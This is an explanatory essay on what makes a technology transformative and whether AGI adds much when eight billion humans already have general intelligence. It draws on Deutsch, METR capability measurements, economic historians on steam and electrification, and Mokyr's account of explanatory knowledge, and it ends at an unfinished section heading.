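# What makes a technology transformative, and whether AI can transform civilisation when humans already have general intelligence

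## Why is existing human intelligence a puzzle for claims about AI?

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems in any domain. A bus driver can also learn to bake, contest a parking fine and work out why a boiler keeps cutting out without training in boiler repair. A pocket calculator is better than almost everyone at long division but can only do arithmetic. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with general intelligence, which could diagnose the boiler, contest the fine and learn other unfamiliar tasks.

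Many AI researchers and companies expect AGI to change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. AI with effects that large is usually called "transformative AI", whatever its abilities. They often reason that intelligence produced farms, factories and hospitals, so a new source of intelligence should produce much more.

Humans have had general intelligence for hundreds of thousands of years, and more than eight billion of them are alive today.

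### The puzzle

If general intelligence transforms civilisations, the billions of people who have it should already have transformed ours, and adding a few million machine minds should make little difference. Five million would increase the number of general intelligences in the world by about 0.06 per cent.

Everyday life offers some evidence that thinking is not the scarce input. Hardly anyone who wants a cure for dementia campaigns for a higher birth rate, although on the simple view medicine needs more people. In much of the world an employer can hire someone for a few dollars an hour, and many capable people can't find a job at all.

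A believer in transformative AI might answer that machines would concentrate on one thing, above all on making better AI, while people divide their efforts among many things. This answer faces a dilemma. If AI research is the most valuable work, the believer has to explain why far more of the world's eight billion people haven't already moved into it. If other work is more valuable, the machines' owners will presumably use them for that instead.

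The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, made the best-known recent version of the argument in a 2025 podcast interview, Sana's *The beginning of infinity*. He said he saw no reason why having AGIs around is "any better than having humans around". He added that the world already has billions of humans and that most of their creativity goes to waste.

### What counts as AGI

The strength of the puzzle depends on what AGI means, and people who use the term disagree. Butterick complains in *Domination*, an essay on AI risk, that AGI has no single empirical definition, whereas everyone knows what landing astronauts on Mars would involve. He quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who defines AGI as any intelligence that is flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability "comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". If the machine is only comparable to a person,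 the puzzle applies in full, because the world gains one more mind of a kind it has in abundance. The number of people already alive is little guide to the effects of a machine beyond any person, because it would supply something that eight billion people don't have between them.

Deutsch uses the term more strictly, for a program that creates explanations and is therefore a person. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he said such a program could do science and art and, in principle, fall in love and be good or evil. None of today's software qualifies. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* reports that one of Deutsch's points in a talk was that progress in AI "is not progress in AGI". Deutsch still expects today's software to speed up progress greatly, much as printing and computers did. He is doubtful about what machine people would add to human ones.

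### AI systems at the end of 2026

Today's leading models can do far more than the chatbots of 2023, which mostly answered a question and waited for the next. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini are large neural networks. Their makers adjust a vast set of numbers until the output fits enormous amounts of text, rather than writing the rules by hand, and then train the model further, partly on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Software that supplies tools and keeps the model working step after step turns it into an agent, which can write a program, run it, find the fault and try again. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI, rates agents by their time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs for it, at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. (The agent itself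 is typically several times faster than the expert.) The horizon was around 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, which METR added to its list in August 2025. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were still rising fast and becoming harder to measure. Models have also proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. They are weaker where success is a matter of judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), though METR rates the newest models "borderline above the bar" at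 this, against "clearly below" it a year earlier. The time horizons also come from tasks that are tidier than everyday work and mostly in software. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80 per cent reliability, estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own internal work.

Benjamin Larsen, who leads a council on AGI at the World Economic Forum, has said on the Forum's podcast that current AI is already general intelligence to some degree. Its uneven abilities are a reason for doubt. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so one model might manage a week's work in one field and only a few minutes' worth in another. Still, current systems are general enough that the puzzle no longer concerns a purely hypothetical machine.

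### Three claims that the puzzle runs together

The argument from eight billion minds mixes three claims: that humans have general intelligence, that they have enough of it, and that a lack of it limits progress. Each claim needs its own evidence, and someone could easily accept one and reject another.

People generally agree that humans have general intelligence, but disagree about whether human understanding has a limit that a machine's wouldn't have. Deutsch thinks there is no such limit, because he sees people as "universal explainers", able to create any explanation that anything could create.

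Whether humans have enough general intelligence is much less clear, because the number of people is a poor measure of the supply. A person takes about twenty years to raise and educate, works perhaps forty hours a week, masters one or two trades, and eventually dies, at which point their skills are lost. Only a small minority spend their working lives trying to discover anything. The waste of human creativity, which Deutsch offers as a reason to expect little from AGIs, seems here to be a reason to expect more, because if most creativity is never applied to an open problem, the supply actually at work is far smaller than eight billion people. Making better use of those people might be cheaper than building AGIs. Five million machines could also do more work than five million people. If they ran 168 hours a week instead of 40, at ten times human speed, they would match the hours of 210 million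 full-time staff. Those inputs are invented, and hours worked don't measure discoveries, but it wouldn't take much for the machines to add more than the 0.06 per cent that a headcount implies.

A worse fault is that the percentage treats minds like loaves of bread, where one extra loaf feeds one extra person. Minds produce ideas, and ideas are non-rival, meaning that everyone can use the same idea at once without using it up. Deutsch's interview with Sana illustrates the difference with Microsoft Word, which anyone can copy a billion times at practically no cost, and a kidney, which a person no longer has after giving it away.

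Discoveries are non-rival, meaning that one person's use of them doesn't leave less for others. A mind that finds a new vaccine can therefore help everybody, however small its share of the world's minds. But non-rivalry also weakens the argument that the number of minds alone matters. Nobody gains much from making the same discovery twice, and a million minds that all think alike may add little more than one.

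It also makes wages a poor guide to what thinking is worth. *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), the Nobel Prize's popular account of that year's economics prize, explains that firms tend to gain less from research than society does, because later inventions build on earlier ones even after the earlier product has stopped earning its maker anything. But a firm with a slightly better product can also take a rival's whole profit, which may make research more attractive than it should be. Which effect is larger varies by market and period. Either way, cheap labour and unemployment don't show that the world has all the invention it could use.

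History is awkward for AI enthusiasts who claim that a lack of ability is what holds back progress. Income per person in Britain and Sweden barely grew from the early fourteenth century to the start of the eighteenth, despite the printing press and Newton's laws of motion. Over the past two hundred years it has grown by around 1.5 per cent a year, which can be explained without supposing that brains improved. Joel Mokyr, the economic historian who received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, attributes much of the difference to explanatory knowledge, meaning knowledge of why something happens rather than a rule or prediction that merely works. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2025) says in its summary of Mokyr's work that people need scientific explanations of why things work, as well as the knowledge that they do, for inventions to keep leading to further inventions.

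Technical know-how in the form of a recipe can run into dead ends because it doesn't show why a process works, according to an account of Mokyr's books on Econlib, an economics website. A cook can make bread by following a recipe, but one who also knows that yeast is alive and gives off the gas that lifts the dough can work out why a loaf failed in a cold kitchen and what to do about it.

The Nobel Prize account also describes Ignaz Semmelweis, a nineteenth-century Hungarian physician who realised that far fewer mothers died in childbirth when medical staff washed their hands. He was right, but he didn't know why handwashing worked and couldn't prove that dangerous bacteria existed. The account suggests that his ideas might have caught on sooner if he had been able to explain them. It's hard to say exactly what was lacking. More intelligence might have produced the germ theory of disease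 earlier. But the shortage may instead have been of decisive experiments, and of doctors willing to hear that their own hands were killing patients, in which case a cleverer Semmelweis would also have been rejected.

The centuries of stagnation show that general intelligence isn't sufficient for sustained progress, but more of it could still be useful now. In 1400, thinking may have been plentiful compared with everything else an inventor needed. It may be scarce in 2026, because laboratories, journals and investors now exist to put it to use.

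### What could machine minds add?

An answer to the puzzle has to name something AI would add that eight billion people don't already supply. The simplest candidate is a greater number of minds, but how much they would help depends on how far a research problem can be divided among them. In its tests, METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand workers could take one each. Debugging a complex system can't be divided this way, because every repair exposes a new fault that only someone who followed the earlier ones can understand.

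Faster minds would help with the debugging. Deutsch accepts that a pure mathematician who thinks ten times as fast will get ten times as much thinking done, but an astronomer whose satellite needs three years to gather its data will still wait three years. Better minds, in the strong sense, would have ideas that no person could have, which is possible only if Deutsch is wrong that people are universal explainers. In a weaker sense, they would have ideas that people could have but are very slow to reach. Cheaper minds would need no new abilities. If an hour of competent thought cost a few cents, people would use it on questions they now leave alone, such as why one village clinic has more infections than the next.

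Some early evidence suggests that machine minds already add more than a headcount would predict. It comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI). According to Mowshowitz, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this. AI research is also a favourable case for acceleration because it happens on computers, with no patients to recruit or satellite to wait for.

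Perhaps none of these advantages matters much outside such favourable cases. Progress would then be held back by things that eight billion minds can't overcome by thinking alone, such as slow experiments or people with the power to refuse a change. AI might still transform civilisation, but it would do so as a tool that people use, as printing did, and it would hardly matter whether the tool had general intelligence.

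## What makes a technology transformative?

The printing press has no intelligence, yet it regularly appears on lists of the technologies that changed the world. Whether it was transformative depends on the definition. Economists usually judge a technology by its effect on growth. People who think about the future of AI tend to define the word by the size of the change, and some philosophers look for changes in institutions and ideas that may never show up in economic output. Five old inventions show where these definitions differ: the light bulb, the dynamo (a machine that turns motion into electric current), the microscope, the printing press and the steam engine.

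### Light bulbs, dynamos and microscopes

*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses three of these inventions as models of how a technology can affect growth. The light bulb is the simplest. As workplaces gradually installed cheap bulbs, workers could see better and had fewer accidents, and output per hour grew faster than usual. Once every workshop had them, growth returned to its old rate, though from a higher starting point. Economists call a one-time rise in output like this a level effect, and a lasting rise in the rate at which output grows a growth effect.

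Suppose an economy grows by 2 per cent a year, roughly the long-run American rate. One invention raises its output by 20 per cent, once. Another raises its growth rate from 2 to 3 per cent and keeps it there. After ten years the faster growth has added only about 10 per cent to output, but it overtakes the one-off gain in the nineteenth year. After a century the one-off gain still leaves output at 1.2 times what it would have been, while faster growth leaves it at about 2.65 times (1.03¹⁰⁰ ÷ 1.02¹⁰⁰).

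The two are hard to distinguish using early figures. If firms took twenty years to adopt the invention worth 20 per cent, the economy would grow by about 2.9 per cent a year during that time, and the figures would look almost the same in both cases until adoption ended.

The dynamo did more than the bulb because it prompted further inventions. A steam-driven factory passed motion to its machines through shafts and belts. A dynamo, some wire and a motor usually did the same job with less waste of energy, which was already worth having, but they also let owners rearrange the factory, and that was a separate improvement. Baily and colleagues describe the result as a series of overlapping light-bulb effects, which together keep growth high for much longer than any one of them could. (The bulb wasn't quite a dead end either, since the demand for lighting led to central power stations.)

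Economists call an invention of this kind a general-purpose technology, a term that Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg brought into growth theory in the 1990s. People use such a technology widely, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions. Computer chips show why the improvement matters. A graphics chip that cost $299 in 2024 did about 50 times as many calculations per second as one that cost $349 in 2007. As computing got cheaper, manufacturers put electronics into more and more products, even inexpensive toys.

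The microscope belongs to a different class, the invention of a method of invention, which makes research itself more productive. Baily and colleagues trace the phrase to the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead in 1925. One of the economists' early examples was hybrid corn, where the procedure for breeding new varieties mattered much more than any single variety. Baily and colleagues' own list includes the telescope, the pendulum clock, the DNA sequencer and the printing press, as well as ways of organising people, such as the scientific society (from 1603) and the corporate laboratory (from 1900).

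In principle, this is where a growth effect should come from. A bulb helps people make things they already know how to make, while a microscope helps them discover new things, and if discovery speeds up permanently, output grows faster permanently. But that assumes discoveries don't get harder as the easy ones run out. If they do, a better instrument may only stop growth from falling, and the figure of 2.65 will be too high. Discoveries can also come long after the instrument that makes them possible. The compound microscope was more than two centuries old when Semmelweis failed to persuade his colleagues to wash their hands.

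### What counts as general-purpose

Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar published a well-known list of general-purpose technologies in a 2005 book. Baily and colleagues adapted it into a list of sixteen, from the domestication of plants, around 9000 BCE, through writing, iron, the waterwheel, printing, steam and electricity to the internet.

People have disputed the list ever since. In *Economic Transformations*, a review of the book, Mokyr (2006) asked why the list included ships but not the screw, since almost any mechanical construction needs screws. He also doubted that printing belonged on it, because a press only reproduces information, whereas electric power goes directly into making other goods.

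Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, defend the wider list. They count a technology with a single use as general-purpose if that use runs through most of the economy. The printing press only prints, but merchants, churches and governments all used it. They also require that a general-purpose technology have no close substitutes. This excludes the felt-tip pen, which the economic historian Alexander Field had offered as an example of how trivial a supposedly general-purpose technology can be. The same requirement might also exclude the screw, since nails, rivets and glue can often replace it. They concede that the boundary is a matter of degree.

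Field also objected to singling out the dynamo. Inventors had been working on it for decades, and in his view it was the steam turbine that made commercial electric power possible. Bekar and colleagues reply that the technology is the whole evolving body of knowledge about how to generate and distribute electricity, and that the dynamo was one part of it. This seems right, so "the dynamo" in these comparisons is shorthand for electrification.

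They are stricter about pure knowledge, and would class calculus as a general-purpose principle rather than a technology. Calculus has helped people develop many technologies, but it isn't knowledge of how to make or do any particular thing. By that definition, much of the explanatory knowledge that Mokyr thinks so important isn't technology, and a list of technologies leaves out part of what made them possible.

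Bekar and colleagues would define a general-purpose technology only by its features, so that its effect on the economy remains something to investigate. Some economists also require that effect to be large, prolonged and economy-wide. Bekar and colleagues give the example of lasers, which astronomers, surgeons and supermarket cashiers all use. Many later inventions would be impossible without them, but lasers fitted into the existing economy so easily that they caused no upheaval. Economists who required upheaval would have to exclude lasers, and would never discover that a technology can have all the right features without causing upheaval.

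### Definitions by the size of the change

Most definitions of transformative AI are based on its effects, an approach Bekar and colleagues advise against. The comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions comes from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, which began using the term in 2016. Defining the term by effects means nobody has to decide whether a machine resembles a human mind. But it also makes "transformative AI will transform society" true by definition, so that statement can't be a reason to expect any particular machine to transform society.

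Readers also tended to imagine too small a change. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, partly blames the phrase "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means another change on the scale of electricity or computers. He charted six measures of human wellbeing and power across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution was much larger than those that followed the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars or the later industrial revolutions, so electrification was not transformative by this standard.

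The Scientific Revolution hardly shows in the measures used in that comparison, yet Mokyr argues in his review that the Industrial Revolution would have fizzled out if useful knowledge hadn't kept growing. An event can apparently matter a great deal to a transformation while barely affecting the figures for its own time. Muehlhauser allows for something similar when he says that the Industrial Revolution's eventual effects may have been more or less guaranteed by 1810, although most of them came later.

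In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) distinguish three levels of transformative change. All three require change that is practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it, however motivated, knowledgeable or well resourced. Small changes can also meet that condition. For example, nobody has managed to replace the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from 1878. So they also consider breadth (how many parts of life a technology affects) and extremity (how large the change is).

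- **Narrowly transformative** AI could irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war.
- **Transformative** AI could change most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did.
- **Radically transformative** AI could change the measures of human progress themselves as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

Open Philanthropy's "transformative" therefore means the same as their "radically transformative". Two people can agree that AI will be transformative while one means a change as large as the one the car brought and the other means a change as large as the end of farming as most people's occupation.

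Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no clear case of a technology reaching the highest level alone. Steam is the obvious candidate, but historians disagree about how much it contributed. The great transitions seem to have come from clusters of technologies, perhaps together with social changes. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that AI might be an exception of sorts, because it is more a method for producing a cluster of technologies than a single technology.

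Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, sets a similar threshold but also explains what would take AI past it. He thinks AI is beginning to emerge as a general-purpose technology, and that such technologies typically lead to broad economic, military and political change. AI could also become what he calls a revolutionary technology if it ultimately took over human labour in most domains. The closest parallels would then be the coming of agriculture and the Industrial Revolution. This is more informative than a definition based on size alone, because people could observe AI taking over human labour before the transformation was complete.

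### Change that output figures miss

Suppose anyone could make a convincing video of a politician taking a bribe. Courts, newspapers and voters would no longer know what to accept as proof. Economic output may hardly change, and might even rise a little from sales of software that detects the fakes.

Hopster (2021), in *What are socially disruptive technologies?*, argues that the usual idea of disruption is too narrow because it comes from a theory about markets and business. Technologies can also disrupt social relations, institutions, ways of establishing knowledge, basic concepts and values. The mechanical ventilator, for example, disrupted the concept of death in a way that economic growth statistics don't measure. Before it, a person whose brain had stopped working soon stopped breathing, so there was little need to ask which of the two was death. Ventilators kept the heart beating in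 people whose brains would never recover, and doctors and lawmakers had to decide what counted as death.

In *Defining socially disruptive technologies and reframing the ethical challenges they pose*, Anderson, Hopster and Lundgren (2026) give deepfakes (fake videos), cultured meat and birth control as examples of socially disruptive technologies. They argue that the harm is to people's ability to work out how they ought to behave and to coordinate with one another. Some people will have fewer resources than others to cope with this. They count the disruption itself as a burden, even where it leads to moral progress. Birth control, for example, unsettled old expectations about sex and marriage but also gave women far more control over their lives.

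Printing and the microscope do well by this standard. Printing made it much harder for any authority to control what people read, and the microscope revealed unsuspected living things in ordinary pond water. But almost every successful technology unsettles some habit. Mobile phones, for example, changed table manners. Hopster therefore proposes criteria for how disruptive a technology is, but they have no common unit, so comparing the ventilator with the steam engine still requires judgment.

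### Why the effects arrive late

Thomas Edison built generating stations in New York and London in 1881, and electric motors were driving factory machinery within about two years. Yet by 1900 motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*. Only 3 per cent of homes used electric lighting at the turn of the century, according to *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, an account of the work of the economic historian Paul David.

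In the 1980s, computers were spreading quickly while productivity grew slowly. David compared the computer with the dynamo in *Computer and Dynamo* to show that this puzzling pattern had occurred before.

Much of the delay came from the buildings. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which turned a steel shaft running the length of the works. Owners stacked the workshops on several floors around the engine, and all the drive belts ran at the same speed, according to a summary of David's argument at the History News Network. An owner who replaced the engine with one large electric motor kept the shafts, belts and multi-storey layout, and gained little. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. The machines that used the most power then no longer had to be close to the shaft, and owners could arrange all the machines in the order they were used. But that meant redesigning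 the factory, so owners whose steam-powered factories were in good order had a sensible reason to wait.

Once factories began switching from steam to electricity, the change was fast. According to Devine (1983), steam engines still provided about 80 per cent of the capacity for driving machinery at the turn of the century. Electricity was the main source by 1920, and in 1929 electric motors provided about 78 per cent, 45 years after their first use in a factory. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) date the surge in American manufacturing productivity to the years after the First World War, and they don't attribute it to technology alone.

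Steam took even longer. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but steam did not match water power in Britain until 1830, according to *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003). Steam engines at that time made up about 1.5 per cent of the country's capital stock. As late as 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power, and farming used hardly any.

Water power was cheaper than steam for most purposes. To do the same work, an older Newcomen engine burned about 30 pounds of coal and Watt's engine burned 12.5. High-pressure engines reduced this to 5 pounds in the middle of the nineteenth century and to 2 by the early twentieth. High pressure needed stronger boilers, which became economic for textile mills only in the 1840s. Engineers put much more effort into it after 1850, when advances in the theory of heat explained why it saved coal. This explanation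 sped up the development of a technology that had already been working for generations.

Crafts estimates that steam's main effect on productivity came about 80 years after Watt's engine, while electricity's came about 40 years after the first commercial power stations. The published version of the study, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004), puts the peak of steam's effect about a hundred years after Watt. So steam did little for growth during the Industrial Revolution, even though most people associate the two. Total factor productivity, or output per unit of combined labour and capital, rose by only 0.3 per cent a year in Britain between 1780 and 1830. Computers and telecommunications added more than twice as much to American growth each year from 1974 to 1990, when economists were wondering why they couldn't see any effect. The American method of measuring computer prices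 widens this gap somewhat.

Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, argues that the essence of the Industrial Revolution was a new method of invention, which raised the long-run rate of technological progress. On this view, the most important change was that people were getting better at improving machines, including the steam engine.

Growth may even slow when a general-purpose technology arrives. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General purpose technologies*, found that American productivity tended to grow more slowly in the eras of electrification and information technology than at other times, with a slowdown at the start of each. But they end the electrical era in 1930, and Bekar and colleagues object that electricity was still making new inventions possible long after that. Bekar and colleagues hold that the theory predicts neither a slowdown nor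 a surge, so slow growth is not evidence that a transformation is coming.

### The charge of inevitability

Listing past successes and explaining why each took so long can make the next one seem only a matter of time. Fisher and Severini (2025) object to this reasoning in *Making AI Inevitable*, mainly criticising the extrapolation of very long trends. Early in the twentieth century, the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal extraction kept doubling, inferred a general law of acceleration, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Extrapolation has misled sceptics too. In 2005, the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted a levelling-off curve to internet use and expected it to stop growing at about 72 per cent, but in the United States it is now around 92 per cent.

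Fisher and Severini also think it is dangerous to believe that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, because the belief can be self-fulfilling. Companies and governments that hold it will race to get the technology first, and if the technology does become inevitable, that will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

Another problem with the historical comparison is that the list includes only technologies that succeeded. Bekar and colleagues mention hydrogen fuel cells, which had many features of a general-purpose technology but never became efficient enough for most of the economy to adopt. Promoters can also use the dynamo to excuse any technology's lack of results. If it has had no visible effect after fifteen years, they can say that electricity hadn't either.

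Still, most of these objections are to certainty, which the comparison doesn't require. Fisher and Severini themselves accept that one can defend a weaker claim, that AI will probably or possibly transform society. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define their levels by potential because nobody can know in advance what a system will do. In 2016, Open Philanthropy forecast at least a 10 per cent chance that transformative AI would exist by 2036. David warned against taking the likeness between computers and dynamos too literally.

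The claim that a technology's effects are merely delayed can also be checked. The delays in steam and electricity had particular causes, and there were signs that those causes were going away. Each generation of steam engines burned less coal, and manufacturers were building factories of a new design. If costs aren't falling and nobody is reorganising anything, electricity's forty-year delay is a weak reason to expect a technology's effects to arrive later.

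### What a technology can do without intelligence

None of the five inventions can think, so a technology does not have to supply intelligence to meet the standards they meet. Some of the entries below are debatable, especially those for social disruption.

| | General-purpose technology | Invention of a method of invention | Level in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scheme | Socially disruptive |
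|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light bulb | No: wide use, few further inventions | No | Middle, but only as part of electricity | Slightly: more life and work after dark |
| Dynamo | Yes, as part of electricity | Not directly, though modern laboratories depend on electricity | Middle | Yes, through what it powers |
| Microscope | No: too few users | Yes | Lowest, for biology and medicine | Yes: new ideas of life and disease |
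| Printing press | Yes, though Mokyr has doubts | Yes | Middle | Yes: less control over what people read |
| Steam engine | Yes | No | Middle; highest only as part of a cluster | Yes: railways and factory towns |

Even the highest level of transformation doesn't seem to require a thinking machine. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that one critical technology at least started each of the two great transitions, plant domestication for the agricultural revolution and steam power for the industrial revolution. Neither technology supplied ideas, but both gave people more to do with the intelligence they already had.

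AI could in principle have its effects in the same way. Baily and colleagues judge that today's generative AI is both a general-purpose technology and an invention of a method of invention, and they say it needn't be artificial general intelligence to be general-purpose. A program that predicts how a new alloy will behave can save a metallurgist months of experiments, even if it can do nothing else. Such a technology can be transformative even though eight billion human minds already exist, as the microscope was. If anything, those minds help, because people will use the technology.

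Garfinkel's revolutionary technology is the exception, because none of the five inventions is a precedent for replacing human labour in most domains. The steam engine took over work that muscles, wind and water had done, and left people to do the thinking. A technology that replaced labour in most domains would have to do much of that thinking too, whether in one general mind or, as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think possible, in many specialised services. The supply of human intelligence becomes relevant for this kind of technology.

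## Why did intelligent people go so long with so little progress?

The oldest known fossils of our species are about 300,000 years old. Farming began around 11,000 years ago, and sustained growth in income per person began around 1800. Humans have therefore farmed for less than 4 per cent of their history and had sustained income growth for less than a tenth of 1 per cent of it.

Differences in ability could explain only the early part of the delay. The earliest people may have been less able than we are, since skulls suggest that the human brain reached its present shape between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. But even the later date is more than 20,000 years before the first farms, and nobody thinks the farmers of 1700 had worse brains than the factory owners of 1850.

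Before 1800, children planted the same crops on the same land as their parents, according to Caprettini (2025) in *Nobel Prize in Economics*. Incomes sometimes grew, but war, epidemics or natural disasters undid the gains within a few generations. Average growth must have been close to zero, because growth of only 0.1 per cent a year from the first farms to 1800 would have multiplied income almost 50,000 times, yet many people in 1800 were hardly better off than the first farmers.

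Flat incomes make the lack of progress look slightly worse than it was, because better techniques often fed more people instead of making each person richer. There were also far fewer people to invent anything, which some economists think explains much of the delay. Inventions did appear, but surprisingly few led to others. According to an account of Mokyr's work by the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, earlier inventions didn't set off the stream of refinements and new uses that people would now expect from a breakthrough.

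### Deutsch: creativity evolved for copying

Deutsch has to explain an even longer stasis, of as much as two million years, because he thinks *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals were also creative. In the interview with Sana, he argues that they must have been, because they made technology too intricate to come from genes alone. His explanation for the stasis, which he admits is unorthodox, is that creativity evolved for learning what other people already knew.

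Copying a skill is hard because it requires guessing what each action is for. An ape can imitate a simple movement but fails when the movement is part of a complicated plan. A child who watches an adult lower a basket of roots into a stream has to guess whether the adult is washing the roots, softening them or hiding them from the neighbours. Deutsch thinks evolution favoured people who were good at such guesses because they picked up more of their group's skills. They used their creativity to work out what others were doing and what others wanted from them. They could also have used it to look for a better way to build a campfire, but they rarely did.

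He thinks most societies then made it rarer still. In *The Evolution of Culture*, written in 1994 and later adapted for a book, Deutsch (2023) calls a society static if it changes too slowly for its members to notice. He explains static societies through memes, Richard Dawkins's word for ideas that affect behaviour and pass from one person to another. Some memes, which Deutsch calls rational, last because people examine them, find them useful and choose to keep them. Others, which he calls anti-rational, last because they stop people from examining them, for instance by making anyone who thinks of doing otherwise feel guilty or afraid.

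Static societies punish dissent, but Deutsch considers this a "mopping-up operation", because a good idea is very hard to stamp out once people have had it. Bringing up children in a way that prevents them from having new ideas works much better. He suspects that coercion is what prevents them, but says his argument doesn't depend on this.

Even a harmless-looking truth can upset a static society if people understand it. Deutsch's example is the knowledge that a fruit is poisonous. People who understand this will want to warn each other, but someone may also think of feeding the fruit to an enemy, and others may find that a small dose is pleasant or cures something. Each new use changes the society a little. So the members of a society that stayed the same for many generations can't have understood many of their ideas, and must have passed on even the useful truths as rituals and taboos.

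On this account, the Enlightenment let people use the creativity they already had. According to a Kirkus Reviews summary of Deutsch's book, earlier cultures assumed they knew everything worth knowing. The Enlightenment replaced authority with a tradition of criticism, in which people look for good explanations, roughly ones that would stop working if their details changed.

Deutsch argues largely by elimination. If one ordinary person had found a way to grow food with slightly less effort, friends would have copied it, and further improvements would have transformed the society within a few generations. That didn't happen, so he concludes that hardly anyone had such ideas, however much they wanted to suffer less. But a good idea can also fail to survive or spread. The inventor may die before teaching it to anyone, or neighbours with no food to spare may sensibly refuse to risk a harvest on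 it. Deutsch's guess about coercion is also hard to reconcile with hunter-gatherers, who had the longest stasis and whom anthropologists often describe as permissive parents.

Another difficulty is that Deutsch knows of only one long-lived dynamic society, the modern West. A reviewer of *The Beginning of Infinity* in Times Higher Education asks how he would classify the medieval Islamic societies and the earlier Indian cultures, which made discoveries in optics and mathematics centuries before Europeans made the same ones. Deutsch tells Sana that every creative society before ours destroyed itself by impeding its ability to solve problems. That may be true, but with only one survivor, it's hard to tell which of its many peculiarities allowed it to survive.

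### Mokyr: techniques without explanations

Mokyr puts less weight on suppression, although he too thinks a society has to be open to new ideas. According to the Nobel Prize account, he calls recipes prescriptive knowledge and explanations of why they work propositional knowledge. The propositional knowledge behind a technique is its epistemic base.

A technique can work even when people hardly understand why. Nicolas Appert preserved food by sealing it in bottles and heating them, half a century before Louis Pasteur showed that heat kills the microbes that spoil food. Appert's method was a great success, but when canners moved to bigger tins, they could only find out how much longer to heat them by trying different times, and some of the food rotted. Econlib suggests that most inventions in history probably came from this sort of trial and error, with masters passing the results on to apprentices.

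In Mokyr's account, the change came when people who studied nature and people who made things began to learn from each other. Better explanations led to better techniques, which gave those studying nature new puzzles and instruments. As a result, neither group ran out of ideas as quickly as before.

Steam power is a good test of this, and the result is mixed. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 sprayed cold water into a cylinder of steam. The steam condensed, leaving a partial vacuum, and the weight of the atmosphere pushed the piston down. Scientists had shown in the previous century that air has weight, so the engine had some epistemic base, but nobody had a sound theory of heat. Watt noticed that the engine wasted most of its steam reheating the cylinder after each spray, so he condensed the steam in a separate vessel. Engineers at Cornish mines later raised the pressure. From 1811 they published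 regular figures for the work each engine got from a bushel of coal, copied whatever did well, and roughly tripled the average in about thirty years.

The theory came afterwards. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked how much work any engine could possibly get from a given amount of heat. Around 1850, other physicists turned his answer into the modern formula:

maximum efficiency = 1 − (temperature of the condenser ÷ temperature of the steam)

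The temperatures are in kelvins, which start at absolute zero. With steam at 100°C and a condenser at 40°C, the limit is 1 − 313/373, or about 16 per cent. Steam at 180°C, which requires about ten times atmospheric pressure, raises the limit to about 31 per cent. The formula explained the benefit of high pressure. It also showed engineers that replacing the steam with alcohol or air, as several inventors had tried, wouldn't raise the limit, because the limit is the same for every substance.

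Yet most of the saving came before the theory. Crafts's coal figures imply a sixfold saving by the mid-nineteenth century, and only a further two-and-a-half-fold saving by the early twentieth. Trial and error worked well for improving steam engines, while thermodynamics mattered more for other machines. Rudolf Diesel, for example, started from Carnot's theory when designing a new kind of engine in the 1890s. This supports a narrower version of Mokyr's claim, that without an explanation people can improve an existing design for a long time but find it much harder to know what else they could build.

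Nuvolari, in a generally admiring reappraisal, says Mokyr's major works together form a "grand narrative". A narrative this broad is easy to fit to the facts afterwards. A historian can always say that a technique stalled because its epistemic base was too narrow, or flourished because the base was wide enough. To avoid circular reasoning, historians have to measure what people knew separately from how well their machines worked, which is difficult for most of history.

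### High wages, coal and colonies

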